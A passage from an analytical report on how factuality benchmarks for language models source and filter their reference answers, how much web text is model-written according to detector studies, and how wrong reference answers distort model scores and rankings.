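| Drop questions whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | Pages that publishers have closed to AI developers | Open pages, whether accurate or not |
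| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | Surplus questions, such as those asking for dates | Wrong answers that make a question look hard |
| Review conflicts over non-numeric answers | 1,117 | Ambiguous questions and ones on which sources disagree | Errors that all the sources repeat |
| Review conflicts over numeric answers | 1,073 | Questions on which a source differs from the stored number by more than 5% | Repeated errors, and small ones |
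| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | Nothing | A wrong number close to the right one |
| Drop questions that leading models all answer correctly | 1,000 | Easy questions | Wrong answers that the models don't share |

Haas and colleagues removed 3,326 questions, only 145 of them during the two reviews of conflicting sources. The others were repetitive, came from restricted sites, made the benchmark less balanced or were too easy. The word "Verified" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the missing questions had turned out to be wrong.

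Those 145 are nevertheless about 12% of the 1,218 questions that reached the reviews, four times OpenAI's estimated error rate. The two figures measure different things, since a question on which sources conflict may still have the right stored answer. The earlier steps had also favoured hard questions, and a faulty question is more likely to look hard. On the other hand, the 12% leaves out faulty answers that Haas and colleagues corrected instead of removing, and they don't say how many there were.

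They searched for conflicts using the original reference pages and several search-augmented models, which are language models that can look things up on the web. Several models can check more pages than a busy human rater would, but they search the same web, so if a wrong date has spread to every page they retrieve, they will find no conflict.

For numeric answers, a model checked whether all the sources were within 5% of the stored number, and a search-augmented model's answer counted as one of those sources. A model's mistake here usually does little harm, because it only removes a sound question. Corrections are riskier, because if several models repeat an error and a reviewer changes the stored answer to match, that error enters the benchmark. Haas and colleagues had the reference pages to guard against this, and there is no sign that it happened.

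The acceptable ranges are useful because a grader shouldn't fail a model for being off by 46 visitors on Edinburgh Castle's annual total of more than two million. But they can also hide a disagreement about facts. The reference answer for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, with anything from 103 to 107 km accepted. One model answered that the race had been cut to 103 km because of extreme heat. The grader marked this incorrect under the original prompt and correct under the revised one. The benchmark now gives the same credit for 103 km and 105 km, though they can't both be right.

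In the publisher step, Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions to respect publishers that use a file called robots.txt to tell AI developers' crawlers to stay away. The removals had nothing to do with accuracy. Developers are more likely to collect the remaining pages for training, so the reference answers and the tested models are more likely to share an origin. Many newspapers restrict these crawlers, so the final set may rely on Wikipedia even more than the original did. Haas and colleagues found that established encyclopedias were very common among the most frequent domains. They took this as a sign that the sources were credible and varied, but it is better evidence of credibility than of variety.

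Several steps also favored questions that leading models miss. When Haas and colleagues had to choose one question from a group, they looked for one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, and at the end they discarded 73 questions that leading models all got right. An answer counted as right if it agreed with the stored answer. A question with a wrong stored answer therefore survives the final cut if at least one model gives the true answer, but is discarded if all the models repeat the stored error. The final cut happens to remove some of the contaminated references that matter most here, while keeping mistakes of a more ordinary kind.

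Haas and colleagues mention that models with search tools score almost perfectly on the finished set. This is good evidence that few of its answers are ambiguous or differ from what a search returns. But the models could score just as well if some of the answers were false and widely copied.

### Restricting the sources

Builders can also limit which sources annotators may use. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) followed SimpleQA's rules, including the deadline of 31 December 2023, when they built the Korean benchmark *KoSimpleQA*, but they told annotators to avoid unverified community wikis such as NamuWiki, a popular Korean encyclopedia that anyone can edit. They also required two to four reputable links for each answer. The rule against wikis makes it harder for an invented fact to reach the benchmark, but doesn't prevent it, because a newspaper article that repeats something from NamuWiki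 is still an acceptable source.

Two crowdsourcing firms each hired two to four annotators, and each firm's annotators checked the other's work. They rejected 338 of about 1,500 questions. Researchers in language technology then rejected another 226, which left 938. The number of rejections suggests strict checks, though the problems the researchers report are mainly typing errors, ambiguity and answers that change over time. The researchers were experts in writing benchmark questions, not in Korean history or geography. Ko and colleagues don't say whether the checking annotators saw the proposed answer first, so it is hard to compare this check with SimpleQA's.

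A fixed corpus is the strictest form of this restriction. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) had models write short biographies, split these into single facts, and counted the share that English Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. The study used a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, so anyone can still look up the exact text behind a verdict. In SimpleQA, a linked page may have changed since a trainer read it. The early date also limits how much ChatGPT-written text the copy could contain, because ChatGPT had been out for only four months.

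Like any fixed-corpus benchmark, FActScore treats its corpus as correct. SimpleQA's trainers had to find a source on a second domain, and some of them must have noticed a conflict while looking. FActScore uses a single corpus, so no such conflict can arise. Its answers are therefore easy to trace when checking for circularity, but it is hard to trust any individual fact.

### The FACTS suite

The parts of the FACTS suite, which Google launched in December 2025, have different origins. In FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers and three people checked each one. They had to reject an answer if reliable sources contradicted it or if they found no support for it online. They could also propose a correction, which a new annotator had to approve.

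The published examples name a Wikipedia article for each answer but don't give its version. One question is "cristian mijares record", and the answer is the boxer's tally of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. That tally became correct after his most recent fight and would be out of date if he fought again. A version number would let a reader see the article as the annotators saw it.

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, from four sources:

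| Set | Questions | Origin of the questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | Human raters |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Facts from Wikipedia summaries, made harder automatically |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini, from several Wikipedia articles |
| KG Hops | 356 | Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things |

Nearly two thirds of the questions therefore come from Wikipedia, and people wrote only about a sixth. In Wiki Multi-Doc, Gemini wrote both the questions and the answers, and another model checked that each answer followed from the articles. Cheng and colleagues then had three raters check every question in all four sets using Google search, and kept those that all three judged correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

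These raters can catch a model's misreading of an article, but they are less likely to catch an error in the article itself, since a search will often bring up the same article or pages that copied it. The multi-step questions make this problem worse. One requires adding the birth years of three boxers from the 1960 Olympics, and the stored answer is 5821. A rater has to confirm all three years, since one wrong year can make the total wrong, and Wikipedia may be the only convenient source for an obscure boxer.

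In one published example from FACTS Multimodal, the part with image questions, the task is to identify a locomotive in a Mexican museum and give the year it was introduced. The stored year is 1949. In the tested model's reply, the locomotive's line dates from 1939 and this engine was built in 1945. The grader marked the reply as a contradiction. The example doesn't include a source for 1949, so a reader can't tell where the year came from or which event it refers to.

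Google's models also grade most of the suite, which Gemini 3 Pro leads, but this probably doesn't bias the ranking. Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only grader of FACTS Parametric with a panel that also included OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking of models stayed the same.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 7.4 points (63.2% to 55.8%) on FACTS Parametric, which has model-drafted answers, and by 4.4 points on SimpleQA Verified, whose answers came from people. The larger lead could mean that some of Gemini's own errors survived as reference answers. It could also mean that Gemini is more accurate on the topics in FACTS Parametric. A three-point difference between leads on two different sets of questions is too small to decide between these explanations.

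### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark depends much less on Wikipedia but gives a model a larger role. Jackson and colleagues took facts from first-party documentation and from well-known primary and secondary sources, on 42 topics including law, medicine and software. One question is which version of a programming library introduced a particular feature. The library's own documentation is a much better authority on that than an encyclopedia.

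The agent that wrote the questions ran on GPT-5 and worked from the source text, so its mistakes are more likely to be misreadings or missing context than invented facts. An early version of one question asked how much copper ore a mine would produce at a certain price, and the agent removed it as ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit models in the GPT-5 family. They don't discuss whether GPT-5's errors might have ended up in the stored answers, which seems at least as important. They also give no details of how many people reviewed the questions, how those reviewers worked or how many errors they found.

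Jackson and colleagues estimate when the information for each question first became public, and fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information from 2025. Most of the facts are therefore older than the recent increase in model-written pages. But the team used the most up-to-date version of a source where it could, so an old fact may have come from a recently rewritten page.

Outsiders can't trace most of AA-Omniscience's answers because Artificial Analysis released only 10% of the original 6,000 questions. It keeps the rest private to prevent test-set leakage, which is a good reason, but this also prevents anyone else from finding wrong answers among them. The trade-off is milder for FACTS, which makes roughly half of its Parametric and Search questions public. The public part of AA-Omniscience seems representative. For the version launched in October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports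 a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' scores on public and private questions. An audit of the public questions would therefore be a reasonable guide to the private ones, though similar scores don't prove that both parts have the same share of wrong answers.

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in this version. As with SimpleQA Verified, dropping questions that most models answer "correctly" tends to leave in those with wrong reference answers, which then make up a larger share of the set.

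### Leading scores

AA-Omniscience has the most recent results. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer doesn't change a model's score. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the largest share of questions correctly, at 68%. When the benchmark was introduced a year earlier, the top score was 4.8, though the question set was larger and easier then.

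The other leading scores are about a year old. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 68.8% across the FACTS suite, with 76.4% on Parametric and 83.8% on Search. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) also reports 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ko and colleagues ran KoSimpleQA only on fairly small open models. The best was a Korean model, HCX SEED-14B, which scored 34.0% when it reasoned before answering.

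A model's score can depend on how the tester asks the questions. The research group Epoch AI runs its own tests with Haas and colleagues' questions, and in August 2026 it began telling models to guess when unsure. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the test in training.

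| Benchmark | Reference sources | Dates | Checks on the answers | What models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | English Wikipedia | Copy from 1 April 2023 | None on Wikipedia itself | Split biographies into facts; in the automated version, also judged them |
| SimpleQA (2024) | Web pages from at least two domains; Wikipedia for about 3,500 of 4,326 questions | Answerable by the end of 2023; pages could be newer | A second trainer answered every question, a third answered 1,000 | Tested difficulty, flagged faults, edited grammar, compared answers, graded |
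| SimpleQA Verified (2025) | SimpleQA's pages, without publishers that restrict AI crawlers | Same deadline as SimpleQA | The builders reviewed conflicts between sources | Searched for conflicts, served as a test of difficulty, graded |
| KoSimpleQA (2025) | Two to four web pages per answer; no NamuWiki | Answerable by the end of 2023; pages could be newer | Annotators from a second firm, then researchers | Tested difficulty, graded |
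| FACTS Parametric (2025) | Wikipedia, checked against the wider web | Stable or dated facts; no article versions in the published examples | Three annotators, who saw the draft answer | Gemini drafted answers and graded; five other models tested difficulty |
| FACTS Search (2025) | Mostly Wikipedia; also Google's Knowledge Graph and other web pages | Facts unlikely to change within five years | Three raters, using Google search | Gemini wrote some questions and answers, tested difficulty and graded |
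| AA-Omniscience (2025, version 1.1 in 2026) | First-party documentation and other authoritative publications | Recent versions of sources; under 2% of questions in the first version depend on information from 2025 | Human review, with no details of its extent | GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the first version's questions; Gemini graded |

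## Estimating how much of the source material is written by models

After tracing each reference answer to a page, a benchmark builder can estimate how many of those pages were written by models. Page authors rarely disclose this, so researchers use detectors, which are programs that judge from the wording whether a model wrote a text. Some detectors, such as Pangram, are models trained on labelled examples of human and model-written text. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to choose predictable words. Both kinds make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag can differ from the share that models wrote.

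### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity is the share of model-written pages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves unflagged, so a detector with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages. The flagged pages therefore include some of each kind:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

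Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, after the researchers who published it in 1978. It works for any imperfect test, including medical tests.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of a benchmark's reference pages. The true share of model-written pages is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8%. Out of 1,000 pages, models wrote about 82, and the detector flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 human-written pages, for a total of 120. More than a third of the flagged pages are false alarms, so a flag alone isn't enough reason for a benchmark builder to discard a page.

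When few pages are model-written, the estimate depends heavily on the detector's specificity. With the same 12% of pages flagged, changing the specificity from 0.95 to 0.98 would raise the estimate from 8% to 11%, and changing it to 0.90 would lower the estimate to 2.5%. The formula gives a negative number when the detector flags fewer pages than its false alarms alone should produce. This usually means that the specificity is higher on these pages than the builder assumed, or that the sample is too small. With 500 sampled pages, chance alone gives the 8% estimate a range of about 5% to 12%.

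The denominator measures how well the detector distinguishes model-written pages from human-written ones. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the detector flags both at the same rate, and no correction can recover the true share of model-written pages.

### Measuring the error rates

Specificity is the easier of the two to measure, because almost everything on the web before 2022 was written by people. A builder can run the detector on old pages of the same kind as the benchmark's sources and count every flag as a false alarm.

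Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested AI-text detectors on web pages that Common Crawl had archived before January 2022. They had set the open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human-written test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them. Pangram 4, a commercial version, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period.

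A builder who relied on the 1% false-alarm rate would overestimate the share of pages written by models. If the detector has a sensitivity of 0.725 and flags 10% of the pages, a false-alarm rate of 1% implies that models wrote 13% of them, whereas a rate of 4.5% implies 8%.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires texts known to be model-written, and these may not resemble model-written text on the web. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, the open version of Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of model-written English text, depending on the collection. It caught 94% of texts co-written by people and a model, compared with 34% for Binoculars, although the two did equally well on one large collection of fully generated text. In languages other than English, the open version of Pangram caught only 36%.

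That last figure matters for benchmarks such as KoSimpleQA. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.36 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 10% of the pages, the true share of model-written pages is about 25%. Visokay and colleagues' test texts didn't include Korean, so a Korean team would have to measure the detector's sensitivity on Korean text.

Articles whose authors disclose that a model helped with the writing provide a small real-world test of detection. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) identified 15 such articles in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. The detector flagged six. It may have missed the other nine, or those authors may have used the model too lightly for their text to count as AI-generated.

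### The web as a whole

Visokay and colleagues produced the most thorough estimate so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They sorted websites into six tiers by the number and importance of the sites linking to them, and made sure to sample enough pages from the small top tier. They then used a statistical model to correct for the detector's false positives and false negatives, and weighted the results to represent all eligible pages.

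By one estimate, about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

| Group of pages, August 2026 | Estimated share with model-written text |
|---|---|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
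| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The most central tier has about 900 sites, including those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The least central tier contains 90% of all sites, mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The gap between the two tiers barely changed when the team adjusted for language, page length and type of web address.

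Two detectors, Binoculars and the open version of Pangram, scored the English pages, but the 24% estimate depends almost entirely on Pangram. In the statistical model, Binoculars' estimated sensitivity and specificity on real web pages added up to about 1, which means it could barely distinguish model-written pages from human-written ones. If Pangram misses more text from current models than the tests suggest, the 24% estimate is too low.

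Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) did a simpler study for the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They ran 10,000 English pages from July 2026 through the open version of Pangram and found signs of model writing in 10%. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages a month later is three times as high, although both teams used the same archive and detector.

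Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for detector errors, but this explains little of the gap. Their detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so with a sensitivity of 0.725 the corrected share would be only 13%. The teams must also have differed in how they chose pages, extracted the text or set the threshold for flagging a page. Pew Research Center describes a threshold chosen to match a commercial version of Pangram, which probably explains some of the difference in false alarms on old pages (1% against 4.5%). Until someone reconciles the two studies, a fair summary for English pages is between a tenth and a third. In both studies, the share is rising and is much lower on .edu and .gov sites than on .com sites.

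### Newspapers

Newspapers matter because Wikipedia's editors cite them and benchmark builders trust them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The AI detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and model writing, about 9% in total. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, which are more likely to be the source of an obscure local fact.

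The team also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled as generated and 100 labelled as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim (a fluent but false or unsupported statement) in 41% of the generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. These were typically invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. A benchmark builder could easily copy a wrong statistic or date. The model may not have caused the whole difference, because generated articles come more often from small newspapers, which may have fewer people to check facts.

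### Wikipedia

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made the best-known estimate for Wikipedia in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, after setting each to flag no more than 1% of articles written before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%) and Binoculars flagged 96. They subtracted the 1% of expected false alarms from GPTZero's figure to get a lower bound of 4.36%.

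Both detectors flagged 45 of the same new articles, but none of the old articles were flagged by both. This is good evidence that most of the 45 were model-written, since false alarms would rarely coincide. Brooks and colleagues read the 45 and found that eight were advertisements and another eight promoted a political view. Wikipedia's editors and bots had already put warnings on most of the 45, and a careful benchmark builder would probably have avoided those pages. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's newspaper, welcomed the numbers as concrete evidence but had several serious concerns about how far to rely on them.

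That study is more than two years old, and newer evidence covers only part of Wikipedia. In Wiki Education's programme for university students, the share of added content that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after staff began sending warnings, according to the organisation's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Much of that content never reached a live article, and staff removed flagged text that did. Students are also new editors with an assignment to finish, so their rate is probably higher than experienced volunteers'.

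### Pages that ChatGPT cites

Some pages influence answers more than others because chatbots retrieve them more often. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), a study by Graphite, the marketing firm behind the simulation described earlier, examined the pages that ChatGPT cited in reply to about 1,000 questions. GPTZero, an AI-text detector, flagged 38.9% of the pages in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

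These figures are weak evidence about factuality benchmarks. About 84% of the questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses and the like, and companies have a commercial reason to publish many pages on such subjects. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the model-written share was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June. Druck and Smith deliberately left out factual questions with one correct answer, the kind that SimpleQA and FACTS Search contain. They also counted pages of mixed authorship as model-written and didn't correct for GPTZero's errors.

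### Why the figures differ

| Study | Pages | Result | What counts | Correction for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawlable pages, August 2026 | About 24% | Generated or edited | False alarms and missed pages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Generated or substantially edited | None |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% | Generated or mixed | None |
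| Brooks and colleagues | New English Wikipedia articles, August 2024 | At least 4.36% | Significant generated content | False alarms only |
| Druck and Smith | Pages cited by ChatGPT, June 2026 | 42.7% | Generated or mixed | None |

The share of pages written by models is much higher among recent pages. In Bestvater and colleagues' sample, models had written or edited over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release but only 10% of all pages. These figures are consistent if roughly three in ten pages are that recent, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Graphite estimates that models have written about half of new English articles since early 2025. Its study covered only articles and listicles (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026), so it left out most of the web, such as shop pages and old reference works.

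Studies also draw the line between human and model writing in different places. Visokay and colleagues aim to count a story that a reporter wrote and a chatbot polished, while Graphite's article study counts only pages that are primarily generated. For tracing facts, it matters a good deal whether a model supplied a date or only corrected the grammar around it, and detectors can't distinguish the two cases.

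Different detectors can give different estimates even for the same kind of text. Elazar and Antoniak estimated the model-written share of computer science review papers posted on arXiv in 2025, mostly from titles and abstracts. A method based on the frequency of certain adjectives gave 28.2% after correction, and the detector Pangram gave 43.3%.

### Why none of these figures is an error rate

The share of reference pages written by models can be much higher than the share of reference answers that are wrong as a result, because a model-written page can be accurate and a reference answer uses only one fact from it. Suppose models wrote 10% of a benchmark's reference pages, the relevant fact is wrong on 5% of those pages, and the builder's checks catch half of the mistakes. The benchmark would then have 2.5 wrong answers per 1,000 questions from this cause. If models wrote 24% of the pages,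 it would have 6. Nobody has measured how often the relevant fact is wrong or how many mistakes the checks catch for a real benchmark, so these totals are only illustrative.

If the error rates Russell and colleagues found held for all the newspaper articles they collected, about 2% of the total would be generated articles with a hallucinated claim, and about 4.5% would be human-written articles with one. A generated article was much more likely to contain such a claim, but human-written articles probably accounted for more of the faulty ones because there were so many more of them. This is a rough calculation from 100 articles in each group, and it leaves out the mixed articles.

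Some model-written text is also neither clearly true nor clearly false, because a claim that isn't in its cited source may still be correct. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, more than two thirds of the 178 flagged articles described earlier contained such claims.

Detectors can also miss contaminated references. If a local historian asks a chatbot when the Marrow Point lighthouse got electric light and puts its answer, 1928, into a sentence of her own, the page is human-written even though the date came from a model. Russell and colleagues found a similar case in a newspaper article that Pangram labelled human-written, although it contained a quotation that a model had probably produced. The share of model-written pages could therefore be higher or lower than the share of contaminated references, and it can't be used to put a limit on the number of wrong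 answers.

### What this means for a benchmark

For a benchmark drawn mainly from Wikipedia, such as SimpleQA, the share of model-written reference pages is probably low. The estimate of 4.36% applies to new articles, while most Wikipedia articles are older than ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues' figure of about 1% in certain categories also supports a low estimate. Visokay and colleagues' figure of 11.6% for the most central sites is a poor estimate of this share, because that tier includes services such as Wix, where anyone can build a website.

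If the builder chooses recent articles, as in Wiki Live Challenge, the rate for new articles applies to all of them. That rate may well have risen since August 2024. For older articles, the edit history is better evidence than any detector, because a sentence that was there before ChatGPT's release almost certainly didn't come from a chatbot.

For a benchmark drawn from obscure pages, a reasonable first guess at the share written by models is Visokay and colleagues' 27.5% for the least central sites. The share could be higher in an English-language benchmark that uses many .com pages, and it should be lower if the builder picks careful local history sites over travel blogs. A benchmark about obscure subjects may also draw on prominent sites, since even a little-known boxer may have a Wikipedia article.

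SimpleQA's two-domain rule can increase the share of model-written sources, because a benchmark builder who needs a second site to confirm Wikipedia may use a model-written page on a small site.

Most benchmarks use pages from both Wikipedia and small sites, so it is better to estimate the model-written share separately for each and weight it by the number of questions. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers come from Wikipedia, where models wrote 2% of the pages used, and 200 come from small sites, where they wrote 28%. That makes 16 model-written pages from Wikipedia and 56 from small sites, or 7.2% overall. A builder who has time to check only 200 answers against primary sources should start with the ones from small sites.

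## How wrong reference answers change scores and rankings

When a reference answer is wrong, a model gains credit for repeating the error and loses credit for giving the true answer. Its score is unaffected if it declines to answer or makes a different mistake.

### Deriving the effect

The size of the effect depends on three numbers:

- *e* is the share of a benchmark's reference answers that are wrong.
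- *m* is the share of those questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the reference.
- *a* is the share of those questions on which the model gives the true answer.

Let *r* be the model's accuracy on the other questions, whose references are correct. The grader gives the model credit for *r* on those questions and for *m* on the ones with wrong references:

reported score = (1 − e) × r + e × m

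A grader that knew the truth would have given credit for *a* instead of *m*:

true accuracy = (1 − e) × r + e × a

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the error in the score:

reported score − true accuracy = e × (m − a)

This assumes that the grader compares answers correctly and never accepts both the true answer and the wrong one. Since m − a lies between −1 and 1, a score can be too high or too low by at most *e*. The gap between two models' scores can be wrong by at most 2*e*, which would happen if one model repeated every wrong reference and the other answered all of those questions correctly.

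In the following example, model B is more accurate than model A, but A often makes the same mistakes as the references.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| True accuracy | 55% | 58% |
| Score if 3% of references are wrong | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| Score if 10% of references are wrong | 62% | 53% |

If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, which is about OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA, A gains 2.1 points and B loses 1.5, so A scores slightly higher even though it is less accurate. If 10% are wrong, A gains 7 points and B loses 5, which puts A ahead by 9 points.

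Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce the error from wrong reference answers. A score near 55% has a margin of error of about three points with 1,000 questions and one point with 10,000, but this margin covers only chance in which questions the builder chose. A larger benchmark can therefore make a false lead look more certain.

The effect doubles if the benchmark subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, as AA-Omniscience does. A true answer that conflicts with the reference then loses a point instead of gaining one. If 3% of references were wrong, model A would gain 4.2 points and model B would lose 3.0.

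### Near the top of the scale

A perfect model has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so its score is 1 − e. If 3% of the references are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model can only score higher by repeating some of the errors. A model that scored 99% would have repeated at least two thirds of them. The same reasoning applies to models with search tools, which score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified.

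Wrong references also account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent failures. They can explain only a few of the 45 points lost by a model that scores 55%, but could explain most of the four points lost by a model that scores 96%. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5% were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score among the models compared, but rose to second place after the questions were revised. The strong models' scores were probably so close that a few questions could move one model past many others.

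Wrong references can also hide real failures, because people can easily blame a strong model's few remaining mistakes on the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. Leading models of the time still failed some simple questions, including elementary mathematics problems.

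### How often models repeat a wrong reference

The values of *m* and *a* for models A and B are invented, but corrected benchmarks give some idea of real values. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, and repair the flawed ones where they could. On questions whose wording or answer changed, a model's score before the revision is close to *m* and its score afterwards is close to *a*.

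| Model | Revised questions, before (roughly m) | Revised questions, after (roughly a) | Full set, before | Full set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 48.2% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.2% | 48.5% | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
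| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 19.9% | 29.0% |

For every model, *a* was much larger than *m*, so the flaws lowered all the scores. The match with *m* and *a* is only approximate, because rewording a question can also make it easier. The experts also consulted several models' answers while looking for and repairing flaws, which may have made some of the corrected answers more like the answers that models tend to give.

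*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports a more lopsided result. In word sense disambiguation, a model decides which meaning a word has in a sentence. Reviewers changed the labels on 211 items, and GPT-5.5's score went from wrong to right on 190 of them and from right to wrong on 5. But a panel of models had helped choose which labels to review, so the reviewers were less likely to find errors that the models shared.

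Contaminated references probably have a higher *m*, because the error came from a language model. The closest evidence is how often two models agree when both are wrong. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Some of this agreement is chance, because there are so few options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the chance rate at one third for questions with three wrong options and reports substantially higher agreement between models. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Chance agreement is much rarer when the answer is a date, but two models that learned the same wrong date from one page will still agree.

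The rate also depends on which model supplied the reference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. If one model in a pair had written the references, *m* for the other model would be at least as high as that pair's figure.

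### How filtering changes the share of wrong answers

Builders usually filter their questions, which can change *e* even if nobody edits an answer. Suppose 60 of 2,000 questions (3%) have wrong references, and the builder keeps only the questions that a panel of models fails. If the panel fails 40% of the 1,940 questions with correct references, 776 of those remain.

Whether the builder keeps the other 60 depends on whether the models share the errors. If they don't, they fail nearly all of these questions, because even a true answer counts as a failure, and the builder keeps them. If 95% are kept, 57 wrong references remain in a set of 833 questions, and *e* rises to 6.8%. If the models share the errors, they usually "pass" and the builder discards the question. If 20% are kept, 12 wrong references remain among 788 questions, and *e* falls to 1.5%.

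For any filter that keeps a share *w* of the questions with wrong references and a share *s* of the others:

new e = (e × w) / (e × w + (1 − e) × s)

Keeping only the questions where models and sources agree has the opposite effect. A real benchmark probably contains both kinds of error, so the next table starts with 40 errors that the models don't share and 20 that they do, and uses the same rates.

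| | Original set | Keep what the models fail | Keep what the models pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct references | 1,940 | 776 | 1,164 |
| Wrong references that the models don't share | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Wrong references that the models share | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Share of references that are wrong | 3.0% | 5.1% | 1.5% |

Filtering for agreement halves the proportion of wrong references, but 16 of the 18 that remain are errors the models share. These raise the models' scores, whereas most of the errors in the harder set lower them. Errors that raise scores are also less likely to be reported, since a developer has little reason to investigate an answer that was marked correct.

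Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the first kind of filtering on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People had relabelled its validation images and found 11.1% of the original labels wrong. Among the images that all 66 tested classifiers failed, 61% of the labels were wrong. These figures imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled images passed the filter, compared with less than 2% of the others. Milder filters had a smaller effect, with 28% of the labels wrong when one classifier had to fail.

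SimpleQA's filter was also mild, because a trainer could keep a question if any one of four models got it wrong. By contrast, Guo lists Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks whose questions all current models had to fail. That stricter filter may explain both the exam's many flaws and its low values of *m*.

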